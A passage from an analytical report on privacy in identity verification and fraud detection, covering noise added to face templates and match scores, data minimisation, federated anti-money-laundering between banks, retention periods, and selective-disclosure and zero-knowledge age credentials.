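However, 0.5 is the average ε for each number in the converted picture, which has 112 × 112 × 189 of them, or about 2.4 million. Under the paper's own formula these add up to a total ε of about 1.2 million, which is too large to guarantee any privacy. The method may still have practical value, because a network that Ji and colleagues trained to restore the original pictures produced only blurred faces. But an attack like FaceLinkGen needs only the template, and any altered picture that still allows 91 percent of genuine matches must contain most of the template's information.

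### Noise on templates and scores

*Shielding Latent Face Representations From Privacy Attacks* tests the objection by adding noise to the templates. The researchers judged that an ε of 0.1 or less gave the most protection. With noise, the share of people identified correctly fell from 99.42 to 1.28 percent in a set of 80 people and from 85.06 to 0.20 percent in a set of 597. Guessing would give 1.25 and 0.17 percent. The noise also reduced the accuracy of sex predictions to about chance, but the researchers concluded that such templates "lose their primary functionality".

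They probably added too little noise for the stated ε, apparently through the same mistake as in the experiment on SHAP explanations. They scaled the noise to the largest straight-line distance between two templates (2) instead of the largest sum of absolute differences across all 512 numbers (about 45). The real ε could be as high as 2.3, about 23 times the stated 0.1. Matching failed even though the noise was probably less than the stated guarantee requires.

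Adding noise to the similarity score is more promising, because the score is a single number. In *ScoreShield*, Razeghi and Rahimi (2026) add noise to the scores and cut off any result outside the possible range of −1 to 1. The table shows their results for one network, with δ = 0.0001. The last column uses NIST's limit of one false match in 10,000.

| ε | Accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild | Genuine matches accepted on IJB-C |
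|---|---|---|
| No noise | 99.70% | 93.72% |
| 100 | 92.05% | 86.85% |
| 70 | 86.72% | 75.10% |
| 35 | 71.52% | 17.60% |
| 20 | 61.67% | No threshold meets the limit |

Guessing would score 50 percent in the middle column. Even at ε = 100, which provides practically no privacy, the system makes many more mistakes than without noise. At ε = 20, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.45 by the paper's formula, enough to make a stranger look like the customer. The privacy guarantee also covers only one release of scores.

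These results are much worse than the theoretical minimum of 9.2 because the noise has to cover the largest change in score that replacing a template could cause. A system could get closer to the minimum by deciding first and then reversing a few decisions at random. Matching would then work at an ε of around 10, which still lets an attacker become almost certain. The objection therefore fails in practice as well as in theory. Adding noise to scores could still hinder attackers who use the scores to improve a fake face step by step, but a company would have to test such attacks to show this.

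### Measuring ε from the outside

Some researchers estimate ε from a system's outputs instead of deriving it from the noise. *Picture the Epsilon* (Zareian Jahromi, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of doing this on artificial templates with a known ε. Two gave large values even when nothing could leak because every person's outputs followed the same distribution. A third, which converts a classifier's results directly into ε, often gave infinity in this case.

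Only a version of the test that kept training and test data strictly separate gave a statistically valid answer. It trains a classifier to tell two people's outputs apart, fixes every choice, and then tests the classifier once on unused data. The result is a lower bound on privacy loss, so it can disprove a privacy claim but not prove one.

The researchers then applied the test to FaceFusion, a program that replaces the face in a picture with a donor's. Even after five successive replacements, each with a new donor, the test detected traces of the original person in all 50 selected pairs of people. The median lower bound was 1.7, which means that the output could still raise an attacker's odds of guessing the right person by a factor of about 5.5. FaceFusion's developers don't claim that it protects privacy, but companies that blur or swap faces before sharing pictures can't assume that software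 is unable to identify the original person just because the face looks different to people.

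## Evidence on collecting and keeping less data

Data minimisation reduces the amount of data a company has to protect, while federated learning and added noise protect data it has already gathered. A company can collect fewer fields about each person, share them with fewer recipients, delete them sooner, or accept an answer such as "yes, over 18" in place of a record. Researchers have measured in some detail what banks lose by sharing less payment data, but there is very little evidence on how well an identity check works with fewer inputs.

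### Fewer fields

Developers usually test whether a model needs a field by removing it and measuring how much worse the model gets. *Algorithmic Data Minimization for Machine Learning over Internet-of-Things Data Streams* (2025) recommends a similar procedure for network traffic from connected devices. The developer ranks the inputs by how much they help the prediction, keeps the best 10 to 15, and then reduces the data further to make users harder to identify. The researchers found that accepting a loss of about 1 percent in accuracy usually gave a good balance between accuracy and privacy.

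That tolerance would be far too loose for fraud detection, because fraud is so rare that a bank could delete every field and typically lose less than one percentage point of accuracy. The bank should instead set the number of alarms to what its staff can review and count how many more frauds it misses without the field. Fields can also overlap. A phone's coordinates and a city derived from its IP address may each add little when the model already has the other, but removing both could make detection much worse.

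Verification companies don't seem to publish such tests. The closest evidence comes from Smile ID, which checks identities across Africa. In Smile ID's *2026 Digital Identity Fraud in Africa Report* (2026), nearly 90 percent of the checks it rejected for suspected fraud in 2025 came through apps containing its own software, up from 15 percent in 2023. This software collects device and behaviour signals that the company doesn't get when a client sends only pictures. Because the figure is a share of rejections, it doesn't show whether the extra signals help catch fraud. If 90 percent of all checks also came through the software, the signals might not be helping at all. A fair test would run the same checks with and without them.

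Even with a good test, a company must already have a field to learn that the field is unnecessary. *SoK* (2025), a review of data minimisation in machine learning, points out that choosing among fields in this way protects people from later theft but not from the collection itself. The remaining fields also keep their full detail, so a model that needs only an age band may still receive a date of birth. *Only Whats Necessary* (2026) adds that the law leaves room for interpretation, and that machine-learning systems usually cannot directly measure whether data is necessary.

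A company could limit the problem with a pilot. It would decide how much extra fraud the new field must catch, collect the field from a limited number of people who had agreed to it, and delete the data if the field fell short. Veriff, an Estonian verification company, flagged 3.7 percent of attempts as potentially fraudulent in 2026, according to its *Identity Fraud Report 2027*. At that rate, 13,500 applicants would include about 500 suspicious ones, enough to notice a field that catches another 25 of them but probably not one that catches another five. Fraudsters adapt, so the company would have to repeat the pilot from time to time, but it could test the field without collecting it from millions of people.

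### Fewer recipients

Banks have a better-tested way to share less data. When a customer of Bank A pays someone at Bank B, both banks record the amount, time, direction, currency and type of payment. *Pricing Cross-Bank Context in Federated Anti-Money Laundering*, published in October 2026 by researchers in Lugano, measured how much laundering banks can detect from these duplicate records before sending each other anything about particular accounts.

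The researchers used artificial payments and divided the banks in the data into 4, 8, 16 or 32 groups, each acting as one simulated bank. The simulated banks used federated averaging to train a shared graph neural network, a model that assesses a payment partly from the other payments around it. The researchers tested six designs of this network and three levels of information that each simulated bank could have about accounts at the others.

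| What a bank knows about an account elsewhere | What the other bank sends | Effect on detection |
|---|---|---|
| All the payments between that account and its own customers | Nothing | The largest gain |
| The same, plus the account's total numbers of incoming and outgoing payments | Two whole numbers, at three dates | A further gain in most settings, often enough to match a model trained on pooled data |
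| A numerical summary computed from all the account's payments | A long list of numbers in every round | A gain only for some networks and some divisions of the banks |

In a test with four simulated banks, a method that used each bank's own records had a median F1 score 0.275 higher than a version that ignored payments between banks. That comparison overstates the method's benefit, since those payments made up 65 percent of the data and no real bank would discard them. The more useful result is that the F1 score fell by only 0.008 for one network and 0.028 for another when the data was split among 32 banks instead of four. With 32 banks, each one saw on average only about a quarter of the activity of the outside accounts it dealt with, down from 37 percent with four.

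The two counts help detect patterns that show up in the number of payments. Suppose 40 people at ten banks all send money to one account at Bank B. Bank A sees the four payments its own customers made, which look harmless, but the count shows 36 more. Counts are less useful when money travels in a circle through several banks, because they don't show which account closed the loop. The detailed summaries helped detect these circular payments, especially with 32 simulated banks.

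The researchers then used separate artificial data to test whether the shared information would still be useful with differential privacy. In these data, each payment involved 16 accounts at other banks, and the detecting bank saw only a tenth of their activity. An exact count for each account raised the AUPRC by 0.047. At ε = 0.1, the gain was still 0.042, although the noise changes each count by about 20 on average and no account had more than 80 payments. The errors probably cancel in part across the 16 accounts. At ε = 0.01, the gain fell to 0.004.

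Noise did much more harm to the detailed summaries. In the test where they were most useful, they raised the AUPRC by 0.147 without noise. With enough noise for a worst-case ε of about 195, which guarantees practically no privacy, the model did worse than one that used only the bank's own records.

The guarantee for the counts covers a single payment. For an account with 80 payments, it weakens to ε = 8 after one release at ε = 0.1 and to ε = 24 after three, so the counts could still reveal that a customer is very active. The guarantee also doesn't cover the model updates that the banks exchange in training. The noisy counts haven't been included in the test with 32 simulated banks, and the researchers say that validation with real banks is still to be done.

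Using a bank's own records has a subtler privacy drawback. Bank A builds up a profile of Bank B's customers, who never agreed to anything with Bank A. Bank A receives no new data, but it uses the data it already has for a new purpose.

### Shorter storage

The simplest way to limit the privacy risk from identity documents and selfies is to delete them once the check is over. Some companies do this within minutes, while others keep them for years.

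| Company | What it keeps | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Ping Identity | Personal details and images | 30 minutes by default, with an option to keep nothing |
| Verifymy's *Age Assurance* | The selfie used to estimate someone's age | Up to 28 days |
| Blockpass' *Data Privacy & Compliance* | Customer data from identity checks | Two years |
| Veriff, for larger clients | Images, video, document data, device data and face templates | 90 days, then three years in an archive |
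| Entrust | Photos, videos and sound | Up to three years |

The short retention periods are good evidence that the check itself doesn't require keeping data for long. Verifymy deletes the face template, which it calls a face map, immediately after estimating the person's age. It keeps the picture for audits, to answer client queries and to improve its service, but keeps no identifying information where adult-content laws forbid it.

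Companies may also keep data longer than their published retention periods suggest. If one of Veriff's clients shortens its retention period, the change applies only to new checks by default. Backups can last another 90 days, and Veriff may keep data for its own purposes, such as developing its service, regardless of the period the client has chosen.

How much early deletion would help depends on how long an intruder has access. For example, an intruder might copy everything for 151 days, the length IDScan.net gives for its own breach, at a company that runs about 700,000 checks a day, the volume IDScan.net advertises.

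| Images deleted after | Images in storage when the intruder arrives | Images exposed after 151 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 15,000 | 106 million |
| 90 days | 63 million | 169 million |
| Three years | 767 million | 872 million |

Deleting images after 30 minutes instead of 90 days reduces the loss by a factor of thousands if a thief breaks in and leaves within the hour, but by only a little more than a third if the thief stays for five months, because new images keep arriving. Only a check that never sends the image to a central store would have prevented the remaining loss.

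A company can replace some stored data with a token, a stand-in value that lets it recognise a record without holding the original. IDScan.net's help page *How can I control what visitor data is collected and retained?* describes a setting that replaces the identity number with a hash, so the system still recognises a returning visitor. The setting is available on every plan but off by default. A hashed licence number, like the hashed account numbers in Singapore's trial, needs a secret key to resist guessing. Even with a key, the token links all of a person's visits, and the setting does not replace the pictures.

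### Paying to keep less

IDScan.net's cheapest plan lets a business collect either everything or nothing. Collecting only anonymised data from the start requires a more expensive plan, and only the top two plans can delete personal details after a set time and keep the rest. A bar that wants to count its visitors by age group without keeping their personal details therefore has to pay more. Krebs reported that the kiosk analysts who reviewed 26 vendors expect the pricing to reverse, with vendors charging for storage instead.

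Some companies already charge for storing records. According to Click's *Data Retention (Deletion) Policy*, the background-check company deverus stores records free for three years, then charges $0.003 per report per month. At that price, 100,000 old reports cost $300 a month, which is probably too little to make anyone delete them. ZOLOZ, a verification company that runs a searchable fraud database, sells larger capacity by monthly subscription.

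Customers may not reward companies for deleting data. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring User Responses to Online Age Verification Mechanisms Through A Deceptive Experiment*, told 1,635 adults that they had to prove their age before watching film clips with adult themes. The age-check service was a mock-up, and no pictures left the participants' devices. Among those asked for a government identity document, 23 percent completed the check when the site made no promise about their data, and 27 percent did when it promised to use the data only for the check and then delete it.

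The difference was not statistically significant, but with just over 225 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real improvement of several points. The participants were also using an unfamiliar service for something they didn't need, and people opening a bank account may behave differently. Still, the deletion promise clearly didn't persuade most of those who were put off, perhaps because they couldn't check it.

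Some laws make websites keep more data. According to *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026), Tennessee requires them to keep "anonymized age-verification data" for seven years but does not clearly define the term. Websites must therefore pay for secure storage and audits of records they would otherwise have no reason to keep.

### What old records are worth to a fraud team

Fraud teams have good reasons to resist deleting old records, which they use to spot people who try again after being refused, to settle disputes and to retrain their models. The best published figures are on repeat attempts, and they come from companies that sell services to detect them.

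Veriff reports that 55 percent of its fraud refusals were followed by another attempt within 90 days. About half of these attempts were at the same business, and 62 percent of those came within an hour. In almost 9 percent of cases, someone tried the document again at another business, an average of about four weeks later. One in five of the identities that reappeared within a year had been inactive for more than three months.

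These figures support keeping some data for a while, but not keeping everything for years. Keeping records of refused attempts for 90 days would catch about four out of five of the identities that return within a year, and refusals are a small share of all checks. In a single month of 2025, Smile ID traced more than 160,000 fraudulent attempts to 100 faces, some of which appeared over 12,000 times. A list of those faces would be tiny compared with the 200 million checks the company ran that year.

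A list of refused applicants misses people whom the company approved by mistake. Veriff found that among identities it had approved at least once and later refused for fraud, the most active 1 percent went through at least 38 attempts at 12 or more businesses. Re-authentication also requires a record of approved people, because the company has to compare the new face with a stored face or template. When ride-hailing companies rechecked their drivers, about one in five suspicious cases involved a face that did not match the person who had signed up.

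None of this requires a picture of the document. A verifier can use a token made with a secret key to recognise a returning document number, and a protected face template to recognise a returning face under a new name. The tokens and templates still allow tracking, but they are much less useful to a forger than an infrared scan of a licence.

Less evidence supports keeping data for very long periods. In 2025, ZOLOZ's *ID Network Upgrade Notice* announced that clients could search two years of records for signs of fraud instead of 180 days, but gave no figure for the extra fraud this would catch. Biometric Update's *One fifth of ID theft victims will have their identity reused* reports that criminals reuse the identities of more than 20 percent of the victims in the UK's largest fraud database. That database is a shared list of known cases, not an archive of every customer's documents.

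Disputes are a stronger reason to keep pictures, because a person can judge a photograph but not a token. Verifymy keeps them for only 28 days for this purpose, although banks may face complaints much later. A company retraining a model could stop adding records when the model no longer improves, as *Only Whats Necessary* describes. Nobody seems to have published how much worse a document or liveness model performs when its owner deletes old images.

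*Your regulation compliant KYC is not enough to protect customer data*, an opinion article in Biometric Update, argues that archives can also cause fraud when criminals turn leaked documents into forgeries. Veriff found that 31 percent of the fraudulent documents it saw had started as a real person's genuine ID, but it did not establish how many of them came from a verification company's archive. Without that number, it is impossible to say whether a large archive prevents more fraud than it causes.

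### An answer in place of a record

A shop that sells alcohol needs to know whether a customer is old enough, not their name or address. A signed digital credential on the customer's phone can provide only that answer through a method called selective disclosure.

1. The licensing office writes each fact separately, such as "over 18: yes", adds a random number to each and hashes the result.
2. It signs the list of hashes and sends the facts, random numbers and signature to the phone.
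3. When a shop asks for proof of age, the phone sends the signed list and only one fact, "over 18: yes", with its random number.
4. The shop hashes that fact and number, finds the result in the list, and checks the office's signature.

Without the random numbers, the shop could work out a birth date by hashing every possible date until one matched, since a century has only about 36,500 dates. The phone also uses a key locked in its hardware to sign a new number from the shop, so a copied credential won't work on another device.

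This method hides the other facts, but the signature is the same at each use, so two shops can compare signatures and tell that they served the same person. The licensing office also knows whose signature it is. Phones can carry several credentials and use each one once, which stops the shops from linking visits. However, if a shop passes the signature to the office, the office can still identify the person.

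A zero-knowledge proof removes that trail by showing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a small example, arithmetic wraps around at 23, as hours do at 12. A phone holds the secret number 7, and the matching public number is 2⁷ = 128, which wraps around to 13. The phone must prove that it holds the secret number behind 13.

1. The phone picks a random number, 4, and sends 2⁴ = 16.
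2. The shop replies with a random challenge, 3.
3. The phone computes 4 + 3 × 7 = 25 and sends 3, because powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps here and 25 wraps around to 3.
4. The shop checks that 2³ equals 16 × 13³. Both come to 8 after wrapping around at 23.

The two sides are equal because 2^(4 + 3 × 7) = 2⁴ × (2⁷)³. The shop learns nothing about the 7, because the random 4 makes every reply from 0 to 10 equally likely. A phone without the secret could prepare for only one challenge in advance, so it would have a 1 in 11 chance of passing the check. Real systems use numbers so large that this chance is negligible and nobody can calculate the secret from the public number.

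An age proof uses the same idea to show that the state has signed a date of birth for this phone and that the date is at least 18 years ago. The shop sees neither the date nor the signature, so it has nothing to compare with another shop's records.

These credentials are being introduced slowly. A 2024 EU regulation requires every member state to offer a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026 and banks to accept it about a year later. The regulation requires selective disclosure but only encourages zero-knowledge proofs. In the United States, more than a dozen states issue mobile driving licences, generally under an international standard that uses signed hashes like those described above. In slides for a Federal Trade Commission workshop, Corby, of the age-verification trade body AVPA, describes such credentials as keeping all personal data on the device.

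A bank would gain less than a shop from collecting less data, because the law requires it to know who its customers are. But it could receive a signed name and date of birth instead of photographs, and a thief could not use the signed details to copy a licence's security features.

### Tracking and exclusion

An identity check that gives the client only a result can still leave the user's data in storage. Blockpass offers such a check, but its standard policy is to keep the underlying data for two years. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) warns that when a website relies on a company that already knows the user, the company may send a name or full date of birth even though an age range would be enough.

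Issuers could also track people. If a wallet contacts the licensing office at each use to confirm that the credential is still valid, the office learns when and possibly where the owner used it. Shops can avoid this by downloading a published list of cancelled credentials in advance.

So far that is mostly a weakness in designs, but there is a documented case of an intermediary doing something similar. AgeGO provides age checks for several large pornography sites and advertised them as "double blind", meaning the site doesn't learn who the visitor is and the checker doesn't learn what they watch. According to Biometric Update's *Intermediary age assurance provider collecting user data on specific URLs, more*, a technical investigation by the group AI Forensics found that AgeGO was recording exactly which videos people tried to watch. Lavermicocca and colleagues conclude that leaks, misuse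 and the linking of identities with sexual interests remain central threats even with tokens, quick deletion and double anonymity.

Strong privacy can also make abuse harder to detect. If shops can't tell whether two proofs come from the same phone, they can't notice when hundreds of teenagers use one adult's credential to pass age checks. Designers can limit how often a phone produces proofs, but a fraud team that relies on repeated identities would lose much of its evidence.

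Wallets leave out people without a suitable phone or official document. In Germany, for example, the law requires an identity document only from the age of 16. In a paper on age limits for social media, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) notes that checks through a bank or phone contract don't suit people too young to sign one. The Centre considers estimating age from a face the most inclusive method at present, but one that depends on strong data-protection rules.

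The experiment by Lin and colleagues gives some idea of how many people each method turns away. An age estimate based on an email address kept 86 percent of participants, an AI face scan kept 51 percent, and a government document combined with a liveness check kept only 18 percent. The experiment didn't test a wallet, so it's unclear from these results whether people would accept one as readily as an email check or as rarely as a document check.

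### Matching on a phone or a card

If a device the customer owns compares the faces, a bank can accept the result without receiving a face template. Phones already unlock this way. But the bank then has to trust the phone, and Smile ID flagged more than 100,000 attempts a month in 2025 that appeared to involve fake cameras, imitation phones or tampered software. An unsigned match result from such a device is worthless, so the result needs a signature from hardware that an attacker can't easily alter. The result also shows only that the face belongs to the phone's owner, so the bank still has to establish who that is when it opens the account.

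A smart card can also do the comparison. Ganmati, Afdel and Koutti (2025), in *ISO/IEC-Compliant Match-on-Card Face Verification with Short Binary Templates*, shortened each face template to 64 or 128 bits. The card stores one template, counts how many bits differ from the new one, and returns only "accept" or "reject". Hiding the count blocks attacks that use it to improve a fake face step by step. They calculate that checking a 128-bit template would take about 52 milliseconds even on the slowest connection, but they have not yet run the check on a real card.

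Accuracy is the larger problem. At a threshold that accepts one stranger in 100, the system accepted 83.6 percent of genuine users with either 64 or 128 bits. At one in 1,000, it accepted 70.9 percent with 64 bits and 65.5 percent with 128. NIST requires systems to accept at least 99 percent of genuine users while accepting no more than one stranger in 10,000. The test used 412 pictures of 55 celebrities, and the three percentages equal 46, 39 and 36 out of 55, so they seem to rest on one genuine comparison per person. With so few comparisons, the true acceptance rate at the one-in-100 threshold could plausibly be ten percentage points higher or lower.

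The card also doesn't hide the face from whoever runs the check. A computer outside the card turns the new picture into a template and sends it to the card, and the design relies on that computer following the rules. A dishonest operator, or an intruder in its systems, could keep every picture the computer processes.
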